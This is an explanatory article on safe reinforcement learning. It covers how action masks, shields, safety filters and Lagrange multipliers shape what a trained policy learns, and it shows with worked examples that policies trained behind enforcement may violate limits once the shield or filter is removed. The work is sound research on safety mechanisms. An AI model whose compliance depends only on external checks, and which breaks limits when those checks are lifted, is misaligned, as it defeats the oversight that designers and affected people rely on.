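# What constrained reinforcement-learning policies internalize under shields, action masking and Lagrangian penalties

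## Blocking an action and pricing it: the two methods and how to tell what was learned

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. Reward alone is often a poor guide to what a designer wants. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for faster trips may learn to cut across a yard full of pedestrians. Researchers therefore limit what the agent may do, or how often it may do it. Training under such limits is called constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

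A designer can impose a limit by blocking forbidden actions, so that they don't happen whatever the agent picks. The designer can instead penalize violations, which leaves the agent free to commit them but subtracts from its reward each time during training. The agent may look well behaved by the end of training under either method, but it is an open question how it will behave if someone later removes the block or changes the penalty.

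The question matters in practice because a block is hard to keep running. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, points out that a block can require solving an optimization problem at every control step, on a machine with tight computing limits and noisy sensors. An engineer would often rather deploy the trained network without the block, but whether that is safe depends on what the network learned while the block was on.

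### States, actions, rewards and policies

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define it, an MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

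J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

A delivery robot standing at the depot door makes about the smallest useful example. It makes one decision per delivery and has three choices.

| Choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through the yard | 10 | 1 |
| Long way round | 6 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

Cost counts violations, and each crossing of the yard is one violation. A delivery ends after a single choice, so there are no later states and the discount factor plays no role. The example leaves out much of what makes real tasks hard, such as seeing a danger several steps ahead, but it keeps the conflict that matters, in which the action with the highest reward is forbidden and a permitted alternative has a decent reward.

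How does the robot learn which choice to make? Two families of learning rule cover nearly everything that follows, and Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little toward what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

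Here η is a small step size, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, except when it chooses at random to explore.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The update makes an action more likely in a given state if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. Many of these methods get that expectation from a second network trained to estimate values. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic.

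Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from actions regardless of what chose them. Basic policy-gradient methods are on-policy, meaning that their updates are derived on the assumption that the current policy chose the actions in the data. A mechanism that replaces the agent's action with another breaks that assumption.

### A budget for violations

The usual way to write down a limit is the constrained MDP, or CMDP. Each step now yields a cost as well as a reward. The expected total cost J_c(π) is defined like J_r(π), with costs in place of rewards, and the task becomes:

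maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The number d is the budget, the greatest expected total cost the designer will accept. A cost is often just 1 when a certain event happens and 0 otherwise. In a drone network described by Bista (2026) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one cost equals 1 whenever a drone's battery falls below 15% and another equals 1 whenever two drones come too close.

Because the constraint limits only the expected cost, a budget of 0.2 per delivery would let the robot cross the yard on one delivery in five, and the formula doesn't rule out any particular crossing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of CMDPs for safety-critical systems because a policy can meet its budget on average and still fail catastrophically on a single run. The paper requires the probability of failure to be exactly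 zero, which it describes as a limiting case of the CMDP in which the budget is zero or the cost is infinite. So "the policy satisfied the constraint" can mean either that the policy kept its average cost within budget or that its probability of failure is zero, and a comparison between blocking and pricing has to start by asking which one the designer wanted.

### Masks, shields, filters and multipliers

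An action mask is a list, supplied at each step, of the actions the agent may choose. All other actions get probability zero, and the probabilities of the allowed actions are scaled up to sum to one. The robot's mask would contain taking the long way and waiting. Masks suit problems with a modest number of separate actions. The list can come from any source, such as the rules of a board game or an elaborate safety analysis.

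A shield is one such analysis. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one before training from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of the environment. The computation takes later steps into account. In the paper's example, a tank must stay below 100 liters, water can flow in at up to 2 liters a second, and the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (in which case it works as a mask), or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Early shields were meant to guarantee that a bad state would never occur. Newer designs aim to bound the probability of a violation where chance makes that guarantee impossible,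 as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) explains.

Control engineers use a counterpart called a safety filter, mostly for continuous actions such as steering angles or motor commands, where no finite list of safe choices exists. If the agent proposes a safe action, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe one, usually the nearest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls substituting the nearest safe action "projection" and distinguishes it from "replacement", where the substitute, such as a random safe action or an emergency stop, need not resemble the proposal. The filter can be treated as part of the environment, so the agent trains on an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which some actions have different consequences.

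A multiplier blocks nothing. Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d )

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. The policy learns to make L large, while training raises λ when cost runs over budget and lowers it when cost runs under. Bista describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation", which is the right way to think about it. For the robot, a crossing of the yard now earns 10 minus λ.

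Blocking requires the designer to know in advance which actions are dangerous, and with a sound model it can protect the agent from the first step of training. Pricing needs no model, as Krasowski and colleagues note of such soft constraints in general, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. The agent must therefore commit violations to learn from them, which rules out pricing where a single violation is a disaster. These violations also give the agent firsthand data about the forbidden action, which a blocked agent may lack entirely.

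### Proposed and executed actions

When a shield or filter can overrule the agent, each step involves both the action the policy proposed and the action the system executed. Langlois and Everitt therefore distinguish the virtual policy, which is being trained, from the empirical policy, which an observer would infer from watching what the machine does. If a shield always keeps a robot out of a forbidden yard, the robot's empirical policy contains no violations, even if its virtual policy proposes entering the yard every time.

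The executed action determines the reward and the next state. The learning rule, though, needs to know which action to credit with them, and here the designer has a choice. Suppose the robot proposes the shortcut, the shield sends it the long way, and a reward of 6 arrives. Krasowski and colleagues list four records that training could make of this event:

- the proposed action with the reward received, so that "shortcut" gets credit for 6;
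- the proposed action with the reward received minus a correction penalty, so that "shortcut" gets credit for something less than 6;
- the executed action with the reward received, so that "long way" gets credit for 6 and the estimate for "shortcut" does not move;
- two records, one that charges the proposal with the penalty and one that credits the executed action.

All four options are in use or have serious advocates, and none is the obvious default. Bista argues that the critic should learn from the executed action, because otherwise it attaches outcomes to actions that were never executed. But on-policy methods assume that the policy chose the recorded action, and the policy might hardly ever choose the executed one. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect the proposed action to suit on-policy learners and the executed action to suit off-policy ones. Masking discrete actions avoids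 the problem, because the agent can only propose actions the mask allows.

This detail determines whether the policy can learn that the shortcut yields a reward of 6, that it yields less than the long way, or nothing about it at all. Papers sometimes report it in half a sentence.

### What "internalized" means, and two tests for it

Researchers use the word "internalize" in at least two ways. Yang and colleagues use it for an outcome, safe behavior at deployment with no filter running, and warn that a policy trained only behind a filter "may never internalize the constraint". In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use it for training methods that build the constraint into the optimization of the policy, for instance by giving the network a final layer that projects its output onto the safe actions. A method can internalize constraints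 in the second sense and still produce a network whose raw outputs are unsafe until the final layer corrects them.

A behavioral definition of internalization is the useful one here. A policy has internalized a limit if its own proposals respect the limit when nothing outside the policy enforces it. A fixed projection layer counts as outside. The definition doesn't cover what the network represents or why it complies. Internalization can also be partial. Cao and Borrelli trained networks to imitate car-racing demonstrations and ran them without a filter. The network trained by plain imitation broke the constraints in 15% of episodes and the one trained with their scheme did so in 1%, so the second internalized the constraints far better, though not completely.

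The direct check is a removal test, in which researchers train the policy with the mask, shield or filter, switch the enforcement off, and count violations. Some authors assume the policy will remain safe. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), an engineer may discard the shield once training has found an optimal policy. Alshiekh and colleagues disagree about shields that correct the agent after it has chosen an action. They argue that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, whether the agent receives a penalty or the ordinary reward for proposing them during training, so the shield has to stay on.

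Some methods aren't designed to pass this test. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in both phases, and the robot's policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that trigger few overrides. If such a policy fails without the filter, that doesn't mean the method missed its goal, but it matters to anyone who takes over the system and considers removing the filter to save computing time.

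The removal test reveals almost nothing about a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier λ, because the multiplier exists only during training and the finished policy already runs without it. The informative experiment is to lower λ, loosen the constraint budget, or raise the reward for the forbidden action, then see whether the policy still complies. A frozen policy that does not receive λ as an input cannot react to a new λ, so the experimenter must either continue training after the change or use a policy trained from the start with λ or the budget as an input.

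Changing the terms is also useful for blocked policies, because a policy can pass a removal test by luck. Suppose roadworks in the yard had cut the shortcut's reward to 4 during training. The robot would take the long way with or without a mask, so it would commit no violations in a removal test. If the roadworks then ended and the reward returned to 10, further training could teach it to take the shortcut through the yard.

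### Reading a violation

At least three different training histories can lead to the same number of violations in the removal test, so the count alone doesn't show that the policy was relying on the shield.

The policy may never have learned about the danger. If a mask blocked the shortcut throughout training, the robot has no experience of the yard, and its tendency to go there depends on the network's initial weights and how it generalizes from other actions.

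Worse, the policy may have learned that the forbidden action is rewarded. This can happen when training assigns the safe replacement's reward to the action the policy proposed. Proposing the shortcut then earns a reward of 6, the same as proposing the long way, so training does not discourage the robot from proposing the shortcut. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this consequence and consider it harmless as long as the shield stays on.

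Or the policy may be incompetent. A robot that picks at random among three options will cross the yard on a third of its trips and wait at the door on another third. Removing the shield can also reveal incompetence in an agent that looked capable, because one mistake without the shield can put it in a state it never encountered in training. Krasowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reinforcement-learning agents struggle in unfamiliar states.

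To help separate these cases, an experimenter can log how often the policy proposes a blocked action while the shield is still running, and whether that rate rose or fell during training. But the count after the shield is removed means little unless the same test is run on a control agent with the same architecture, task and amount of training that never had the enforcement.

Könighofer and colleagues give a good example of the design in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on a two-player version of Snake, in which a shield prevented collisions, then ran each finished policy for 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. The wins below are from a version of the game that rewards risky play.

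| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Without shield (control) | 913 | 870 |
| With shield | 906 | 698 |

With the shield on, the two policies perform almost identically, so a developer who tested only that way would see no reason to prefer either. With the shield off, the shield-trained policy wins 208 fewer games. The control also wins 43 fewer, so the difference between the two drops, 165 wins, is a fairer estimate of the effect of shielded training. Wins are an imperfect measure of violations because a snake also loses when its opponent is first to eat all its apples.

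The control in this experiment learned to avoid crashes because its reward included −100 for every lost game. Unshielded agents do not always learn to avoid violations. In one of the small grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where an agent can slip into lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. A policy that occasionally committed violations after losing its shield might be no worse than that agent.

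Controls trained with and without a penalty for violations therefore test different things, and the robot experiment needs both. A control trained on reward alone will take the shortcut on every trip, because 10 is more than 6. Comparing the formerly masked robot with this control shows whether the mask left any trace of the limit in the policy. A control trained with a large enough penalty for each crossing will learn to go the long way. If the formerly masked robot does worse than this second control, the limit was learnable and masked training failed to teach it.

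## Action masking: the forbidden action receives no learning signal

Masking is the easiest form of blocking to follow through the learning rule. A policy network that chooses among separate actions ends in one raw score per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

To mask an action, the program replaces the action's logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so the action's probability is too.

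### Why the gradient is zero

After each choice, a policy-gradient update moves every logit by the product of a step size, the advantage (how much better the outcome was than expected) and a derivative. The derivative is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the chosen action a, and −π(b) for that of any other action b. Normally, when an action turns out better than expected, the logit of every other action falls in proportion to that other action's probability.

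Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give a four-action example. All four logits equal 1, the reward is always 1, and the agent happens to choose the first action. The gradients are:

| | First (chosen) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Third action masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

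Without the mask, the update lowers the third action's logit even though the agent never tried that action. With the mask, the gradient for that logit is zero, because the program discards the logit and changing it therefore cannot affect the output.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the policy-gradient update remains valid when a mask overwrites logits. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's weights, and the policy gradient theorem applies to it.

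That guarantee applies to the masked policy. A removal test runs the raw policy, which is the softmax of the logits before any are overwritten. Ordinary masked training has no term that constrains the probability the raw policy assigns to a forbidden action.

### The robot without its mask

Suppose the delivery robot's three logits start at 0 and a mask forbids the shortcut. The robot takes the long way or waits with equal probability, so its expected reward is 3. If it takes the long way, its reward of 6 is 3 above the expected reward. With a step size of 0.1, the update raises the long way's logit by 0.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and lowers waiting's logit by the same amount. If it waits, its reward is 3 below the expected reward, and the two logits change as before. The shortcut's logit stays at 0 in both cases.

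After more training, the long way has reached 3 and waiting has fallen to −3.

| Choice | Logit | Probability, mask on | Probability, mask off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 0% | 4.7% |
| Long way | 3 | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Wait | −3 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A 4.7% chance per delivery adds up. Over 20 deliveries, the chance of at least one crossing is 1 − 0.953²⁰, or about 62%.

This calculation doesn't use the shortcut's reward of 10, so the answer would still be 4.7% if crossing the yard earned a reward of 1,000 or destroyed the robot. The rate is low only because training has raised the logit for the long way. With further training, to logits of 5 and −5, the rate would drop to 0.7%, and a robot that always took the action with the highest logit would never cross.

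That protection disappears if the long way is closed. The unmasked robot must then choose between the shortcut, which still scores 0, and waiting, which scores −3, and it takes the shortcut across the yard 95% of the time. Training lowered the score for waiting because waiting was worse than the long way, but left the forbidden shortcut at its starting score. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, also point out that an allowed action that turns out badly is penalized more than a forbidden one.

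### Shared weights can move the untrained logit

The calculation treats each logit as a separate number. In a neural network, the same weights compute the logits for every state, so training in states where an action is allowed also changes its logit in states where it is masked.

Suppose the mask forbids the shortcut by day, when pedestrians use the yard, and allows it at night. Let the shortcut's logit be b by day and b + n at night. Training at night moves b and n equally. If night crossings go well and the night logit rises to 4, then b rises to 2, and without the mask the robot would cross on 27% of its daytime deliveries instead of 4.7%. If night crossings go badly and the night logit falls to −4, training with the same daytime mask gives a daytime figure of 0.7%.

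Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, one of which, "descend", works only on a ladder down to the next floor. In states where "descend" was forbidden, the probability the masked agent's raw policy gave it rose to roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.023 under a uniform policy. The agent had learned that descending is valuable, but its internal features hardly separated the states where it could descend from those where it couldn't (their correlation was about 0.75 to 0.85). The network received no signal to learn the difference because the mask always blocked "descend" where it was forbidden.

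### Removing the mask in microRTS

Huang and Ontañón tested removing the mask in microRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent earns 1 point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to base. For each action, the agent first selects the map cell of the unit it will command. Usually only two cells hold a usable unit, so a random selection finds one 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and about 0.3% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask covered the choice of unit and of attack target, but not the rest of the command.

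The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, to train agents. They covered four map sizes and four random seeds, and each game lasted at most 200 steps. Some agents trained without a mask and received a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action.

| Map | Return, mask on | Return, mask removed | Invalid units selected per game, mask removed | Best return with any penalty |
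|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

Huang and Ontañón reasonably conclude that mask-trained agents can still produce useful behavior "to some extent" without the mask. On the largest map, up to a quarter of the agent's selections were usable, far above the 0.3% expected by chance.

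The softmax helps explain why larger maps are harder. An allowed action with a logit of 3 gets 59% of the probability against 14 untouched actions at 0, but only 3% against 574 of them. Each forbidden action is individually unlikely, yet together they swamp the allowed one. (Real logits will differ, since the network shares weights across cells.)

The penalized agents are the control for whether the limit could be learned, and on the 4×4 map it could. An agent penalized 0.01 per invalid action earned the full 40 points and almost never selected an invalid unit, while the agent trained with a mask did so 64 times a game after the mask was removed. On the larger maps, the penalized agents learned almost nothing about harvesting. Several made no invalid selections but also earned no points, so they would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only violations.

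This experiment is a weak guide to the robot's problem because the forbidden actions were useless. Selecting an empty cell wastes a turn and earns nothing. If training continued without the mask, reward alone would push the microRTS agent away from invalid actions, but it would push the robot toward the yard.

A second test in the same game, reported in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023), gave a much worse result. It used the same maps and number of seeds but twice as many training steps. With the mask removed, the standard masked agent worked only slightly on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the others.

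In the run logs for the smallest map, which drhou posted in *Drhou's workspace*, the four runs returned 1.8, 3, 8.1 and 15.6 in what appear to be the unmasked evaluations. In three of them, most of the bad selections were of units that didn't belong to the agent, which it selected between 122 and 183 times per game. One plausible explanation is that the network had learned to pick occupied cells but had never needed to learn which units were its own.

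Neither paper explains why the two results differ so much. Ordinary masked training doesn't control the raw scores of forbidden actions, so those scores may well depend on the seed and implementation details. That the limit partly survived in one set of runs is therefore poor evidence that it will survive in another.

### Training without a mask can suppress allowed actions

Masks leave the raw policy unreliable, but Zabounidis and colleagues show that letting the agent try invalid actions and learn to avoid them can also make it avoid those actions where they are valid. An agent that keeps failing at "descend" in ordinary rooms lowers the action's score there, and because the weights are shared, the score also falls where descending is allowed. By the time the agent reaches a ladder, it has almost stopped trying to descend.

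They prove a bound for a simplified network whose features φ(s) are fixed and whose logits are linear in those features. Take an action that is invalid in every state visited so far, and a new state s* where it is valid. After T updates, if the action started at the uniform probability 1/n, then

π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

Here n is the number of actions and K_T is the accumulated downward push. One update adds

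κ = η φ(s*) · E[ π(a | s) |A(s, a)| φ(s) ]

to K_T, where η is the step size, A is the advantage, and the average runs over the states the agent visits. The push is larger when the new state's features resemble those of the states where the action failed. The proof requires that resemblance to be positive throughout, and that the invalid action always be worse than the best valid one.

In Craftax, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training, then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a dungeon-corridor task from the game environment MiniHack, the probability of opening a door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents gave both actions probabilities of about 0.5 to 1 where they were valid.

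The damage was mostly a delay, at least for the paper's largest network. After a billion steps of Craftax, that network had a return of 43.9 without masking and 45.6 with it. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, also keeps the suppressed probability above a minimum.

The result matters to a designer who wants the policy itself to learn the limit, because the learned avoidance can extend to situations where the limit doesn't apply. If daytime crossings reduce the robot's reward, b falls, and the robot also becomes less likely to cross at night, when the yard is empty and crossing is allowed.

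### Training a masked policy to run without its mask

Several methods keep the mask during training but add a learning signal for the forbidden actions. The simplest method samples actions from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the raw one. In the four-action example, the gradient for the forbidden third action is then −0.25 again. Huang and Ontañón call this "naive" masking and found that it made the policy change far more between updates.

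Hou and colleagues show that the naive gradient equals the ordinary masked gradient plus a term that acts on the raw probability of the forbidden actions, with a sign that depends on the advantage. The shortcut's logit falls when the robot takes the long way and does better than expected, and rises when the robot waits and does worse than expected. With separate logits and exact value estimates, these effects cancel on average, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the policy will learn the limit. The naive gradient still helped in their experiments, where returns stayed around 30 after the mask was removed.

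Their off-policy variant did better. It weights each update by the ratio between the raw policy's probability for the chosen action and the masked policy's. For the untrained robot, that ratio is (1/3) / (1/2), or 0.67. PPO, with its usual setting, ignores updates that would push a ratio further below 0.8. So it drops updates from waits that went worse than expected, which would have raised the shortcut's logit, and keeps updates from long trips that went better than expected, which lower it. Until the allowed actions hold 80% of the raw probability, the shortcut's logit can only fall. In the logs for the 4×4 map, the variant's return was about 40 in all four runs with the mask apparently off, but it still selected an empty cell about ten times a game.

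Lassoued and colleagues propose a more direct signal for factory scheduling. They add a term to the training loss, equal to a coefficient times the total probability the policy assigns to forbidden actions before masking. This lowers those actions' scores regardless of the agent's reward. They intend the term for fixed scheduling rules and exclude random machine breakdowns, because an agent gains nothing from learning a mask that only simulates outside events. The added term should make the policy less dependent on its mask, but they report no test with the mask removed.

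Zabounidis and colleagues instead train the network to predict the mask. Extra outputs estimate whether each action is valid, using the true mask as the label, and these estimates replace the true mask at deployment. The training loss gives more weight to mistakes that would change the policy's behavior most. On Craftax, their largest agent had a return of 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with the predicted one, which is close to the 43.9 achieved by the agent trained without a mask.

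The reported score of an agent trained with ordinary masking fell sharply to −0.9 when the true mask was unavailable. This score doesn't show what the agent's raw policy would have done with all 43 actions available, because the evaluation used predicted masks and the agent had no trained predictor.

The predictor lowered the raw policy's probability of descending where that was forbidden, but the agent still relies on a mask, which is now learned and can be wrong. The paper reports that the predictor is 99% accurate. If that is an average over individual actions, the predictor would mislabel an action about once every two or three steps in a game with 43 actions. Most such errors do little harm in Craftax, where an invalid action usually has no effect, but a robot could drive into the yard if its predictor wrongly marked the yard as allowed.

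## Shields and safety filters: learning in a world where unsafe proposals have safe effects

A mask hides forbidden actions from the agent. A shield or safety filter can instead let the agent propose any action, then execute a safe one in place of an unsafe proposal. The agent then gets a learning signal for the unsafe proposal, but the signal comes from the safe action.

### How a shield is built

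Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at every moment or at the next one. Their coarse model of the water tank covers the water level and the possible rates of flow. It omits how the heater's energy use depends on the level. That relationship does not affect safety, and the agent learns it from its reward.

A program combines the rule and the model into a game. In each round, the environment picks the next observation from those the model permits, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing no matter what the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

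The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield takes less than a second. The shield contains limits that the designer never wrote down. Besides preventing the valve from opening above 93 liters, it opens the valve when the water runs low and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 liters, because once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 liters can drain out in that time.

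Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield prevents every violation as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. If the real tank can fill faster than the model assumes, the shield no longer guarantees safety.

Many environments have no perfectly safe actions. For these, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes a risk for each state and action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a chosen threshold, such as 0.01. If every action's risk is above the threshold, it permits the least risky ones. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over a long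 episode can exceed it.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield that acts before the agent chooses works as a mask and affects learning in the same way. One that acts afterwards needs a substitute for each rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action, provided the shield always makes the same substitution in the same situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* leaves the choice to the user and suggests the least risky action, the safe action with the highest Q-value, or a fixed action such as braking. Correcting proposals afterwards works with any learning algorithm, including those that can't accept a mask, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding* warns that it may bias the learning signal.

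In Alshiekh and colleagues' version of shielding, the agent always credits the executed action with the reward it earned. The rejected proposal can receive either a punishment or the same reward as the executed action. The shield has to stay on in both cases, because punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy never makes them, and if they receive the executed action's reward, they can be part of an optimal policy.

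### The filtered problem and its theorem

Oh and colleagues turn the second case into a general theory. They start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever without failing. An action is safe in a state s of Ω if every state it can lead to is also in Ω.

A filter is a function φ(s, a) that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. Oh and colleagues call it perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions in every state of Ω:

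- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

They then treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent's proposals have the transitions and rewards of the actions that replace them:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

This is an ordinary MDP in which every action has safe effects. The three-part theorem about it assumes that training starts inside Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time.

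The first condition on φ ensures that the agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm trains it. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs also converges on the filtered MDP, as long as the algorithm's requirements, such as sufficient exploration, still hold there.

The third part concerns performance. Write π for the learned policy and π_exec for what the machine does when π runs through the filter. With a finite list of actions,

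π_exec(a | s) = Σ π(a′ | s), summed over all proposals a′ with φ(s, a′) = a

If π is optimal in the filtered problem, then π_exec is safe and earns as much as the best policy that never risks failure in the original problem. In symbols, for every s in Ω,

V(π_exec, s) = max V(π′, s), taken over all safe policies π′

where V is the expected total discounted reward from s. The result also holds approximately, in that a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem yields an executed policy within ε of the best safe one.

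The proof shows that the agent maximizes over the same set of outcomes in both problems. In the original problem, it maximizes over the safe actions. In the filtered problem, it maximizes over all proposals, but the filter returns only safe actions and leaves every safe proposal unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The two problems therefore have the same optimal value.

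This answers the common objection that filters limit how well an agent can eventually perform. A perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance, but one that also blocks some safe actions might, since the best safe policy may need one of them.

### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it follows the edge of a circle as fast as possible and must stay inside the wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate Ω exactly, so the filters rely on a learned fallback policy meant to keep the car safe.

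The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It permits the proposal if the car can safely slow almost to a stop within that time, and otherwise executes the fallback action. The value-based filter skips the simulation and uses a neural network's estimate of whether the situation is safe.

Across five random seeds, training with the rollout-based filter produced no violations in either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, the two filtered agents earned about as much reward as an unfiltered agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards randomness in the policy. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned clearly more reward than the others.

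These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but the zero violation count is weak evidence about what the policy learned, because a policy proposing random actions would also have scored zero through the same filter. The unfiltered SAC agent is more informative. Its training episodes ended at each violation, which cut off further reward, and its violations became rarer during training. So the agent could learn much of the limit in these tasks, though it had real collisions while learning.

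### What optimality leaves undecided

The theorem concerns the executed policy, but a removal test runs π itself, and the definitions barely restrict what π proposes. The following argument is an inference from those definitions, and Oh and colleagues do not make it.

Suppose the filter maps two proposals a and b to the same executed action. Then a and b have the same transitions and reward in the filtered problem, so they have the same value whatever the agent does next, and a is optimal exactly when b is. Since π_exec adds their probabilities, moving probability from a to b changes neither the executed behavior nor the reward.

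The optimal policies of the filtered problem therefore include one that proposes only safe actions and would pass a removal test. They can also include one that proposes an unsafe action at every step, if the filter always replaces that action with the best safe one. Which policy training produces depends on factors outside the theorem, such as the initial weights, the learning rule and the safe action the filter substitutes.

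The filtered problem also contains no states outside Ω, so the policy is never trained to recover from one. There may be no policy that can guarantee safety from such a state.

### The robot without its filter

Suppose again that a filter sends the delivery robot the long way whenever the robot proposes the shortcut, and that training credits the reward to the proposed action. Proposing the shortcut then earns 6, the same as proposing the long way, and waiting earns 0.

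All three logits start at 0, and training follows the exact gradient, which averages over all actions instead of sampling them. The gradient for each logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. The expected reward starts at 4, so with a step size of 0.1, the logits for the shortcut and the long way each rise by 0.1 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.067, and the logit for waiting falls by 0.133. The logits for the shortcut and the long way are still equal after this update, so every later update also changes them by the same amount.

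| Proposal | Executed action | Reward | Probability at start | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Long way | 6 | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| Long way | Long way | 6 | 33.3% | 49.9% |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

With the filter on, the robot takes the long way on 99.9% of deliveries, which is almost the best safe behavior. With the filter off, it cuts through the yard on half of them. Its average reward rises from 6 to 8, so a developer who watched only the reward would think removing the filter had improved the robot.

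The mask in the earlier example left a crossing rate of 4.7%, and further training lowered it. Under this filter, training raises the rate from a third to a half, because the robot learns that proposing the shortcut is better than waiting.

The split is even only if the two actions start out equally likely. The gradient is larger for the more likely action, so any lead grows. If the shortcut's logit starts at 1 and the other two at 0, the robot proposes the shortcut 58% of the time at first and 96% of the time once waiting has fallen to 0.1%. If the long way gets the head start, the shortcut ends at about 4%. Real training samples actions, so chance breaks the tie early and later updates tend to widen the gap. Runs that differ only in their random seed could therefore give very different results in a removal test. An algorithm that rewards randomness, such as SAC, pulls the shortcut and the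 long way back toward equal shares.

The action the filter substitutes matters even more. Suppose the filter makes the robot wait whenever it proposes the shortcut. Proposing the shortcut now earns a reward of 0, and its logit falls together with the logit for waiting. By the time the robot proposes the long way on 99.8% of deliveries, it proposes the shortcut on 0.1%.

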